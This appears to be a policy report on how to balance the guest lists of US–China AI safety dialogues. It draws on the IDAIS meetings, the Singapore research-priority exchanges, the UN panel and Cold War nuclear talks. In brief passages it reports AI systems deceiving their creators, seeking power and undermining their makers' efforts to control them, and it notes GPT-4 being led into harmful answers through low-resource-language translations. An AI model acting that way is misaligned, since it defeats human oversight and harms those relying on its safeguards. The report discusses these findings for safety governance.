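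The United Arab Emirates votes very differently from Australia, but its AI industry depends heavily on American chips, and OpenAI is a partner in a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi. Organisers of an AI dialogue may therefore want to ask whose chips, cloud services and money a participant's employer relies on.

### Which countries change group

Several countries change group when a convener switches from the treaty test to the voting test:

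- Brazil moves from US ally to neutral.
- Thailand and the Philippines, both treaty allies, also look neutral. In Lowy Institute's *Voting alignment* figures for 2024, they agreed with Southeast Asian countries 96.2% and 94.6% of the time, and neutral Singapore falls between them at 95.4%.
- Israel moves from outside the alliance system to the American side.
- Switzerland and Austria move from neutral to leaning towards the United States.

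Russia would count as unaligned under a strict treaty test. Its votes mainly show opposition to the United States, so the case for calling it China-aligned rests more on its close political partnership with Beijing.

The treaty test is the better starting point for balancing the blocs, because participants are far more likely to know that Japan is a US ally than to know its voting score. The convener can then correct obvious misfits by counting Brazil as neutral and Israel as US-aligned. None of these measures shows how Chinese participants would classify a country, so it makes sense to ask a few of them before settling the list.

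### How many people are available

The table combines the counts of expertise with the evidence on alignment. A dash means the country is outside the top ten on that measure, though it may still have papers.

| Country | AI safety papers, 2019–2024 | Highly cited safety papers | Where to look for people | Evidence on alignment | Group for counting seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 313 | Google DeepMind, AI Security Institute, universities | Treaty ally that votes closer to the US | US ally |
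| Canada | 1,486 | 209 | Mila (a research institute in Quebec), government institute | Treaty ally, 74% agreement with the US | US ally |
| South Korea | – | 99 | LG AI Research, government institute | Treaty ally, same Security Council scores as Japan | US ally |
| Singapore | – | 165 | Nanyang Technological University, National University of Singapore, government institute | No treaty, votes with its neighbours | Neutral |
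| India | 2,327 | 100 | Universities, government institute | No treaty, 85% agreement with Southeast Asian countries | Neutral |
| Switzerland | – | – | ETH Zurich, EPFL | No treaty, leans towards the US in votes | Neutral |
| United Arab Emirates | – | – | Technology Innovation Institute, Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI | No treaty, votes far from US allies, but has strong American AI ties | Neutral |
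| Brazil | – | – | Universities | Rio Treaty, but 36% agreement with the US | Neutral |
| Russia | – | – | Yandex, Sber, universities | No treaty with China, never voted with the US on the 24 resolutions | China-aligned |

There seems to be no published count of suitable people outside the US-allied group, so this is a rough guess. Singapore and India together have about 265 highly cited safety papers. If a typical senior researcher contributed to four of them, that is about 65 people. ETO defines safety broadly, so suppose a third of these people work on the dangers of advanced AI, which leaves about 20. Swiss researchers, and government testers and model developers across the neutral countries, might add another 20.

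That makes about 40 people, though the true number could easily be half or twice that. If one in three is free and willing to come, the convener has around 13 to choose from. This is enough to fill four neutral seats with people who know the subject, but several dialogues doing the same would have to share guests. A convener could start looking for names among the contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which both list people with their institutions.

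China-aligned countries have far fewer experts. None of these countries is among the top ten for safety papers. Russia's best-known developers include Sber, which is under US sanctions. A convener who needs technical people from this group can expect to find a handful at most.

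## Inviting experts from US allies: technical depth and perceived bias

Experts from US allies are easier to find than experts from neutral countries, and a few are among the world's most famous AI scientists. The best evidence on whether Chinese participants mind having many allied experts in a dialogue comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have included such experts from the start and publish the names of people who sign their statements.

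Four scientists convened the first dialogue in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Counted by institution, one was from Canada, one from the US and two from China. This gave the founders a bloc balance of zero, but the first guest list was far from balanced.

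### What the five meetings agreed

The participants met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* dates the meeting to 18–20 October, so 31 October, the date usually given, is probably when the statement came out. In general terms, the signatories called for coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance to stop uncontrolled development from creating unacceptable risks.

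**Beijing, 10–11 March 2024.** The second group was more specific. It proposed "red lines" for AI developers, under which nobody should build systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The next day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organizers.

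At the meeting in Venice on 5–8 September 2024, participants called AI safety a "global public good". They proposed international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies and more money for research into checking the safety claims of companies and governments. Under the text published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross lines like those drawn at the previous meeting, in Beijing.

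The meeting in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025 was about AI deception. The signatories said that some AI systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' efforts to control them. They wanted mandatory safety testing, red lines that outsiders could verify, and an international body to coordinate standards.

In London on 17–19 April 2026, the group discussed cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces its statement, which includes a forecast that within a year people with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. The signatories asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and, if necessary, a delayed release. They wanted this agreement in a legal compact, not only in voluntary promises. They said the United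 States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, as did other places with significant capacity to develop, deploy or evaluate AI, which could include countries such as the United Kingdom. Bessent's aim for the official dialogue, announced a month later, was similar, though no public evidence connects the two.

### Counting the signatories

The table counts the people listed on the series' website, IDAIS, by the country of the institution they worked for at the time. London is missing because Tsinghua AIR names only its best-known participants.

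| Country of institution | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| Canada | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 4 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| Neutral countries | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| International organization (OECD) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **19** | **24** | **31** | **32** |
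| **Bloc balance** | **+9** | **−3** | **+5** | **+1** |
| Balance without the organizers' staff | +7 | −5 | 0 | −3 |

The organizers' staff, from FAR.AI and the Safe AI Forum, all count as American here, but counting some of them as British would not change the balance. Leaving the staff out is a little unfair to the Western side, because several Chinese signatories in Shanghai worked for the two Chinese institutions that hosted that meeting. A few people have no affiliation on the website, so the table classifies them by their best-known jobs. FAR.AI's page on the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, tags a few more people as signatories, but including them would not change any balance by more than one.

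The number of allied experts barely changed, from six in Oxford to five at each of the next three meetings. The balance shifted from plus nine to minus three mainly because the number of Chinese signatories more than tripled between Oxford and Beijing. A convener who worries that the list is one-sided can therefore correct much of the imbalance by inviting more Chinese experts, without dropping any allied ones.

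Only 7 of the 106 signatures came from neutral countries, and three of those were from the same doctoral student at ETH Zurich. The other four came from two Singaporean officials, one of whom signed twice, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. No signatures came from a China-aligned country. IDAIS is therefore good evidence about meetings with allied experts, but not about whether experts from neutral countries would have done better.

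### What the allied experts added

Bengio helped found the series and signed all four statements counted above. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Hinton also has a Nobel Prize. The organizers put Hinton's name first when they announced the Shanghai statement. Newspapers in China and elsewhere report warnings from him that they would not report from a less famous researcher.

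The two men's contributions to the discussions are harder to determine because the statements don't record who proposed what. Neither man was building frontier models at the time. China supplied more people who were than the United States did. Its signatories included the chief executive and the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, the head of research at ByteDance and a co-founder of StepFun, and all three companies develop large models. Sam Bowman of Anthropic was the only employee of a leading American developer on any of the four lists.

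By the definition used here, the allied experts added less technical depth than their fame suggests. They did bring long knowledge of the science, some distance from both governments and from the companies, and expertise in governance. For example, Robert Trager, who directs Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, signed the statements from the Beijing meeting onwards, and his institute co-hosted the London meeting. A convener looking for people who test models every day would do better with allied government testers, none of whom appears on the four lists.

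### Effects in China

The clearest possible effect is institutional. In February 2025 a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, profile four people who were closely involved, and all four had signed IDAIS statements:

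- Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, signed all four. He runs one of the country's leading programmes for computer science students and has received a public letter of praise from Xi.
- Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who advises the State Council, signed three.
- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, signed three.
- Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who also leads a safety institute for the city of Beijing, signed three.

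The document that the association presented at its launch includes proposals familiar from the dialogues: scientific consensus on red lines, which the Beijing signatories had also called for, and early warning thresholds for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, which had been a topic in Venice. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, was one of the launch's two hosts and co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue five months later.

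This doesn't prove that the dialogues produced the association. Fu and Xue were worried before they met Bengio at a dialogue. Fu had led work on principles for safe and controllable AI in 2019, and Xue chaired the body that in 2021 published norms requiring AI to remain under human control. Some ideas may also have come from the Chinese side. Xue was the lead drafter of a July 2024 Chinese paper that called AI safety a global public good, two months before the Venice group issued a statement under that slogan.

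Singer and colleagues give more weight to other events, especially Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British and American governments announced their safety institutes there, which gave Chinese experts something to match. IDAIS most plausibly played a supporting role by giving people who were already influential in China a network abroad and some practice in agreeing on wording with foreigners.

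Engaging the association also offers only modest benefits so far. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and it showed few signs of testing models itself, although some of its member institutions do. Its main job was to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mostly to take part in the global discussion. In an October follow-up, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) still saw obstacles to turning its ambition into influence.

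Asilomar, sometimes offered as proof that a one-sided guest list does no harm, shows that an ally-heavy meeting can influence the allies. It provides almost no evidence about whether such a meeting can influence the other side, which is the question that matters for AI. Only 12 of its 139 participants came from countries not allied with the United States, so its bloc balance was about plus 121, if the Soviet Union and Poland take the place of China and its partners. But the body that turned its recommendations into rules was American, and that body's own scientists and grant holders were well represented at the meeting.

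### Has anyone in China objected?

There seems to be no public record of a Chinese participant or official complaining about the Canadians and Britons at IDAIS. Singer and colleagues describe no such complaint in their history, which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and party documents. The guest-list controversy they do mention was in the West, where Britain drew criticism for inviting China to Bletchley Park.

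Participants' actions are better evidence of perceived bias than their silence. Oxford was the most lopsided of the four meetings, and its setting probably added to any impression of bias. It was held at Ditchley Park, which is run by a foundation that works for the renewal of democratic societies, states and alliances, according to CHAI's press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Yet all four Chinese signatories from Oxford signed again in Beijing. Five experts from US allies took part in the Shanghai meeting, even though two Chinese institutions were partners in the event and presumably had some say over the guests.

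Public disagreement with an allied expert didn't end the relationship either. In February 2025 Fu Ying published an article in the South China Morning Post that challenged Bengio's warnings about releasing powerful models openly. She argued that open models may be easier to misuse, but that outsiders can find their faults more easily. Open release matters to China, which has many of the leading open-source developers. In July she and Bengio signed the same statement in Shanghai.

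This evidence is limited because a count of signatories leaves out people who saw the guest list and declined, and guests who accepted have little reason to criticize the others in public. Attendance can also change for reasons unrelated to the guest list. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had signatories at each of the first three dialogues but none in Shanghai, which took place shortly after the United States put the academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations. Nobody has said that this was the reason, but it is at least as plausible as an objection to the Canadian participants.

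I still expect Chinese scientists to accept a few experts from US allies when, as here, Chinese institutions help convene the meeting and have plenty of seats.

### Small circles and the institute network

Beijing does object to something that sounds similar, the "small circles" its delegation criticized in Geneva, but that complaint is about states making rules for other states. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the alternative the foreign ministry proposed in 2023, to discuss an international institution to govern AI within the UN framework. A meeting of eight Chinese scientists and three Canadians makes no rules for anyone, so the objection doesn't directly apply to it. It could apply if the convener presented the group's statement as a standard that other countries should adopt.

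China attended the Bletchley Park summit at the invitation of the United Kingdom, a close US ally, and signed the declaration there, so the objection isn't really about who hosts. China also signed the final statement of the Paris summit in February 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists the European Union, India, Japan and Singapore among the other signatories, while the United States and the United Kingdom abstained. It would have been wrong to assume that Japan and the EU would side with Washington on that occasion. Moving everything to the UN would create the opposite problem of weak US participation, since the United States sent only working-level officials to the UN's 2026 session on AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

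The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a better example of a small circle. If the European Union counts as an ally, the network's ten founding members had a bloc balance of plus eight, and the United States was its first chair. At first, China's absence could be explained by its lack of an official counterpart to send. That explanation no longer held three months later, when CnAISDA launched. Its founders wanted safety institutes around the world to share their methods.

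The exclusion affects unofficial dialogues indirectly. A tester from the British institute is a useful guest, but the institute belongs to a network that has not admitted China. Some members have made their own contacts with China. Singer and colleagues report that Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on adversarial testing of AI systems, and that the British institute has approached Chinese organizations.

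The complaints that Chinese experts made in 2026 were about American policy, so inviting experts from neutral countries instead of US allies would not have addressed them. In a report that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, Olcott, Leahy and colleagues (2026) spoke to people who had taken part in informal US–China talks before the September summit. Both sides were afraid of losing control of very powerful systems. But Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, whose institute took part, was disappointed by an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development while keeping America ahead of China. Her colleague Sun Chenghao objected to American claims that Chinese companies had advanced by "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* also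 notes that Beijing resists measures that could stop it from catching up.

### A Canadian chair and a British sponsor

The *International AI Safety Report* is a useful comparison because its leadership looks far from neutral. The governments that met at Bletchley Park commissioned it, Bengio chairs it, and the British government provides the secretariat and publishes it. If allied leadership were enough to deter Beijing, China would probably have stayed out.

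Chinese experts and the Chinese government have supported the International AI Safety Report under its Canadian chair, Yoshua Bengio. Singer and colleagues record that Zeng Yi sat on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition, that Ya-Qin Zhang was a senior adviser, and that a member of Concordia AI helped to write it. Zhang and Yao were among the advisers for the 2026 edition. In February 2026, TIME reported that China was among the governments backing that edition and that the United States had declined to do so. Chinese institutions did not play down Bengio's role either. Liu and Yuan (2026), two researchers at Fudan University, named him in the headline of *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*.

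Backing the report commits a government to little, because the report summarizes research and contains no binding rules. The writers also have full discretion over the content, so a government can support the exercise without accepting every finding. The panel is much broader than any IDAIS guest list. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member. China may have accepted Bengio partly because so many other governments were watching over his work. The case shows that Beijing can tolerate a chair from a US ally within a broad structure, but not that it would accept a small meeting full of allies. It also shows that a convener can satisfy China and still lose US support.

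### Experiments on perceived bias

Psychologists have studied why people on opposite sides can each find the same thing unfair. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same American television news reports about the 1982 massacre of Palestinian civilians in Beirut. Sixty-eight favoured Israel, 27 favoured the Arab side, and 49 were neutral or had mixed views. The students then rated the coverage from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in its favour).

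The pro-Israeli students gave the coverage an average of 2.9 and the pro-Arab students 6.7, so each group thought it favoured the other. Pro-Israeli students also recalled 57% of the references to Israel as unfavourable, compared with 26% for pro-Arab students. The neutral students' average was 3.8, which suggests that the coverage may have leaned slightly against Israel, but that can't explain why the two groups saw bias in opposite directions.

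A list that is balanced on paper could get the same reception. Shanghai's balance was plus one, but a Chinese reader might notice that Americans and their allies outnumbered the Chinese, and an American sceptic might notice that China had more seats than any other country. Reaching zero won't remove either impression, so there is little point in dropping a valuable expert to move the balance from plus two to zero. There is more reason to correct a balance of plus nine, because outsiders with no stake would see that lean too.

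The second relevant finding is reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because the other side made it. In the 1980s Stillinger, Epelbaum, Keltner and Ross asked people in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Among those told that the plan came from President Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or good for the United States. The figure was 80% among those told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44% among those told it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

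Maoz, Ward, Katz and Ross found the same pattern with a real document in *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002). Jewish Israelis rated a proposal by their own government lower when the researchers told them Palestinians had written it.

In the arms control survey, the unnamed analysts did almost as well as the president. That seems encouraging for experts from third countries, provided people see them as independent analysts. Nobody has tested whether a Chinese official would see a Canadian professor as independent or group them with the Americans. Joint authorship is safer because when Yao and Bengio present a text together, readers in both countries can find someone from their own side among its authors. IDAIS has worked this way from the beginning.

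These experiments apply only partly to AI scientists. The participants were mostly students and passers-by, and they judged news reports and peace plans rather than choices of dialogue participants. People who agree to spend three days discussing AI risk are also self-selected for an interest in cooperation. But expertise alone is unlikely to protect them from the same biases. In the Stanford study, partisans who knew more about the conflict tended to see more bias. Koehler found in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993) that practising scientists also rated a study more highly when its results agreed with what they already believed.

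Perceived bias also seems to depend on the size of the audience. In *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect* (2004), Gunther and Schmitt showed the same text to people with strong views on genetically modified food, either as a newspaper article or as a student's essay. Readers saw hostile bias in the article but not in the essay, probably because an article can sway the public. If so, a private workshop with five allied experts should arouse less suspicion than a published statement listing the same five. The people most likely to object are officials and commentators who read the names afterwards without having heard the Canadians disagree with the Americans.

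## Inviting neutral or China-aligned participants: acceptance and technical depth

A convener needs to decide about neutral and China-aligned participants separately, because a Singaporean and a Russian would change a meeting in very different ways. Guest and colleagues group "neutral or China-allied" countries together as the alternative to US allies.

If bloc balance were all that mattered, China-aligned participants would be a more efficient choice than neutral ones. In the earlier example, four experts from US allies gave the meeting a balance of plus four. The convener could bring that to zero by replacing all four with people from neutral countries, or by replacing two with people from China-aligned countries and keeping the other two.

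### What each group could add

A neutral expert has less reason to defend either government's record, and some neutral experts know things that American and Chinese testers may not. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority describe a regional "red teaming" challenge, in which people try to make a model misbehave. It tested advanced models for Southeast Asian languages and values, with experts from countries including Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. This matters for safety because researchers at Brown University found in 2023 that GPT-4 would often answer harmful requests translated into less common languages such as Zulu.

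The main drawback is that there are few such people, perhaps 40 across all the neutral countries, so a convener who insists on filling many neutral seats will soon be inviting diplomats and policy researchers instead.

China-aligned guests could make Chinese participants feel less outnumbered and might persuade officials at home who would ignore a Canadian. But Chinese participants don't seem to have asked for them, and the countries that participants in the October 2025 Beijing dialogue wanted to invite did not include any China-aligned ones. China-aligned guests make most sense in a meeting about wider rules, because their governments would have to apply those rules. They are much harder to justify at a technical workshop, because these countries have few experts.

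### How Washington might react

American officials would probably object more to a Russian guest than to an Indian one, but it is hard to say how strongly. Nobody from a China-aligned country signed any of the four IDAIS statements counted earlier or appears as a contributor to either Singapore document, so there is no recent example.

The legal problem is easier to predict. US sanctions on Sber generally forbid Americans to do business with the bank or provide it services. An American company's lawyers might therefore keep its researchers away from a workshop with a Sber employee, even if a conversation would be lawful. Organizations sometimes overreact to such rules. In May 2019, soon after the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, the US-based engineering society IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the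 Commerce Department clarified what the rules allowed.

Inviting a Russian university researcher carries less legal risk than inviting a Sber employee, but critics in Congress could still easily attack the choice. Government testers and company staff are the US participants most likely to withdraw, and they are also the hardest to replace.

### Who went to Singapore

Singapore's government held its first scientific exchange on AI safety on 26 April 2025, about ten weeks after the Paris summit. *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025) reports that Max Tegmark of MIT thought Paris had left a false impression of disagreement about AI safety. The second exchange took place on 18–19 May 2026, three days after Trump and Xi's Beijing summit ended.

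Each exchange produced a list of research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) explains that a committee of eight wrote a draft from existing research agendas, sent it to every participant, and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments.

The table counts the people named as committee members, writers or contributors in the two documents, by where their first-listed employer has its headquarters, so Google DeepMind counts as British. The 2025 total is 113, compared with 111 participants on the conference website (SCAI, 2025).

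| Employer's country | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 32 |
| US allies, including the EU | 35 | 18 |
| China | 15 | 21 |
| Singapore | 21 | 29 |
| Other neutral countries | 0 | 6 |
| China-aligned countries | 0 | 0 |
| International body or unclear | 2 | 9 |
| **Total** | **113** | **115** |
| **Bloc balance** | **+60** | **+29** |

These figures are approximate because some small non-profits work in several countries, but no reasonable reclassification would bring either balance near zero. Although the host was neutral, two-thirds of the contributors in 2025 worked for American or allied institutions, and every neutral contributor worked in Singapore.

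| Type of employer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that build large AI models | 11 | 11 |
| Governments and their testing bodies | 20 | 16 |
| Universities and research institutes | 47 | 35 |
| Non-profits, other companies and international bodies | 35 | 53 |

Technical depth does not seem to have suffered. In 2025 the company researchers came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and government testers came from Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. No Chinese company was listed. The 2026 document from the Singapore AI Safety Institute includes one person each from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, and six from American companies, counting Google DeepMind as American. American and Chinese developers are more closely matched there than they were at IDAIS. The document also suggests that people from American companies will sometimes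 join a document that lists Huawei, despite the Entity List.

The six neutral contributors from outside Singapore give more reason to doubt that neutral experts could replace allied ones. Three worked for Geneva organizations specializing in diplomacy and governance, one for India's technology ministry, and one for an Indian research group that studies technology and society. Only the sixth, from the Abu Dhabi company G42, worked for a model developer. Of the 29 Singaporean contributors, 13 came from universities or research programmes, so Singapore supplied plenty of technical depth.

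Neither document lists anyone from a US federal agency. The only American public employee listed, in 2025, worked for New York City. The second document includes two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. So a neutral venue didn't bring the two governments' testers together.

### Why the lopsided list was acceptable

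Chinese experts took part in a meeting with a bloc balance of plus 60, and more of them came the following year. The makeup of the drafting committee may help explain why. In 2025 it had three Americans, two Canadians, two Chinese and one Singaporean, a balance of plus three. In 2026 it had four Americans, two Canadians, five Chinese and three Singaporeans, a balance of plus one. The three lead writers that year worked at Harvard, Cambridge and the Beijing organization Concordia AI. If Chinese participants know that their colleagues help write the text, the number of Americans in the audience should matter less to them.

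The subject was also fairly easy to agree on. Both documents cover technical research and leave out policy, and contributors spoke for themselves. The documents focus partly on "areas of mutual interest", where rivals can share results without losing much competitive advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety information. Tegmark told Davies that companies could discuss their safety concerns without giving away their "secret sauce". Xue Lan of Tsinghua called the 2025 document a promising sign at a time of geopolitical fragmentation.

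The 2026 priorities are more politically awkward. They include clear red lines for AI that can undermine human control, and hardware that could let companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments without revealing secrets. It is still much easier to agree that someone should research such hardware than to agree to install it.

The exchanges are good evidence for using a neutral host with a carefully balanced committee, but only weak evidence for inviting mostly people from neutral countries, because Singapore didn't do that.

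### The UN scientific panel

The United Nations has tried a more geographically balanced way of choosing participants for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Secretary-General proposed the panel's 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them. The founding resolution lists expertise and a balance of regions and genders as selection criteria. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two can have the same nationality or employer.

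Brookings describes a panel with members from all five UN regions, chosen from a search across 140 countries. Its cap on members per country limits the United States and China to four of the 40 seats between them. But the two countries have roughly 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the panel's first report. A body with those rules will have few people suited to a detailed discussion of unreleased models.

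The panel's members do have expertise, though. One co-chair is Bengio and the other is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The first report covers seven subjects, including security, human rights, jobs and child safety, so the panel needs many kinds of specialist. The report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the panel's evidence.

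Even so, the United States voted against the panel's members when the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. Its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The co-chairs come from Canada and the Philippines, both US treaty allies, so American officials were objecting to the UN doing the job at all, not to the co-chairs' bloc. A convener who wants American officials to read the results should be wary of presenting a dialogue as part of a UN process, even though Chinese officials would probably prefer that.

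### The Geneva Global Dialogue

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Brookings describes it as the first AI forum to include all 193 UN member states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists delegations from 163 countries. According to CADE, more than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers.

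Broad participation changed the agenda. The organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Most groups put safety first, and only governments ranked capacity-building first. Capacity-building means help with the computing power, skills and institutions that poorer countries need to develop and govern AI. Governments can reasonably want this, and a meeting about worldwide rules would lack legitimacy without it, but it could take up much of the time in a three-day workshop on loss of control over AI.

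At a discussion on 23 July that Brookings helped to organize, several people saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract, which is unsurprising given that it had 3,000 participants and covered four themes in two days.

### China's proposed organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted the idea at that year's APEC summit. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish it, according to Brookings, and its headquarters would tentatively be in the city. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation.

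A convener could look at the signatories when deciding whether a country is China-aligned, but a signature is weak evidence because a government may join for access to Chinese technology while keeping close ties with Washington. The United States also leads groupings of its own, such as Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths with 24 signatories. Singapore was among the first to sign the Pax Silica declaration, but few people would call it a US ally on that basis.

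The new organization doesn't solve the problem of expertise either, because signing an agreement doesn't give a country researchers who test advanced models.

### Two remedies from the nuclear talks

Diplomats negotiating over nuclear weapons tried both remedies for a one-sided table: equal numbers from each bloc, and later the addition of neutrals.

The Ten-Nation Committee on Disarmament opened in Geneva in March 1960 with five Western members (the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Italy) and five Eastern ones (the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania). With the Soviet Union in China's place, its bloc balance was zero. The Eastern delegations walked out in June. The even split didn't keep the talks going, but it probably wasn't why they failed. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May, and a summit in Paris had then collapsed.

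Scientists had done better with a similar arrangement two years earlier. At the 1958 Conference of Experts, specialists from four Western and four Eastern countries spent seven weeks in Geneva discussing how to detect nuclear tests. They agreed on a network of 160 to 170 monitoring stations on land and wrote a joint technical report, though American data soon cast doubt on how well the network would detect underground explosions. The conference is probably the best precedent for inviting China-aligned experts, and it depended on the Eastern bloc having enough scientists who knew the subject.

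In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union kept the ten countries and added eight non-aligned ones: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt). Brazil and Mexico belonged to the Rio Treaty, so "non-aligned" was a loose label then, as it is now. France never took its seat.

In April 1962 the eight neutral countries proposed a compromise on a nuclear test ban. Existing national stations would do the monitoring, and an international commission of scientists would examine suspicious events. Both powers accepted the proposal as a basis for talks, partly because it was vague about inspections. The Americans thought a country would have to let inspectors in, and the Soviets thought it could refuse. The eight never resolved this disagreement. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1963 treaty by themselves in Moscow,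 and it left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

### What Sweden brought

Sweden is the most useful of the eight cases because it had its own expertise. Its defence research institute had studied nuclear weapons when the country was considering building a bomb. In 1965 Sweden proposed that countries pool their earthquake data to detect underground tests, an idea that became known as the "detection club". It opened a seismic observatory at Hagfors a few years later.

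In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts with members from both blocs and from neutral countries. Swedish scientists chaired it until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The group ran trials in which countries exchanged and analysed seismic data, and the treaty's worldwide monitoring system grew out of this work.

The Swedes came from a neutral country and also had instruments and measurements that the two powers could use. An AI equivalent would be a testing institute in Singapore or Switzerland that runs the same evaluation on an American model and a Chinese one and lets both sides inspect the method. One difference is that seismometers in other countries can detect an underground explosion, whereas an outside tester needs a company's permission to examine an unreleased model.

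Sweden was also less neutral than it looked. In 1994 an official inquiry reported that Swedish governments had secretly prepared during the Cold War to receive military help from the West. The Soviet Union had worked with Swedish chairs anyway, which suggests that useful technical work can matter more than perfect neutrality.

### Do neutral go-betweens do better?

Some related research by political scientists on mediators goes against the usual preference for neutrals. The best-known argument is in Andrew Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), which mathematically models when one side in a dispute will believe what a mediator tells it about the other.

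In a simplified example, country A can make a hard demand or a modest one. The modest demand always leads to a deal worth 6 points to A. The hard demand is worth 10 if the opponent is bluffing and gives in, but 0 if the opponent is serious and fights. A thinks there is a 70% chance of a bluff, which makes the hard demand worth 7 on average, so A will make it and accept a 30% risk of war.

Now suppose a mediator knows whether the opponent is bluffing. If she cares only about peace, she will always say the opponent is serious, because that makes A back down. A knows this and ignores her. If she instead wants A to do well, she will tell A to press a bluffing opponent, so A can believe her when she says this one will fight. A's average result then rises to 8.8 points, and the war never happens.

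A Swiss scientist known to want cooperation might assure Chinese officials that American fears about losing control of AI are sincere, but they could reasonably reply that she would say so in any case. The same assurance would be more convincing from a Chinese scientist, or from someone in a China-aligned country who has often criticized Washington. This is one of the better arguments for including a few people known to sympathize with China.

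Isak Svensson's *Who Brings Which Peace?* (2009) tested a similar idea on peace agreements in civil wars from 1989 to 2004. He found that agreements were more likely to include arrangements such as power-sharing and outside security guarantees when a biased mediator had taken part. He argues that neutral mediators mainly want the war to end and may hurry the parties into an agreement with few such arrangements, while biased ones make sure the text protects their own side. However, mediators choose which wars to enter, so differences between the wars may explain some of this result.

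The theory is mixed. Kydd's own later model, in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), favours fairly impartial mediators when the problem is mutual distrust rather than bargaining over a prize. Mutual distrust seems closer to the problem in AI safety, where each side is unsure whether the other would honour a precaution.

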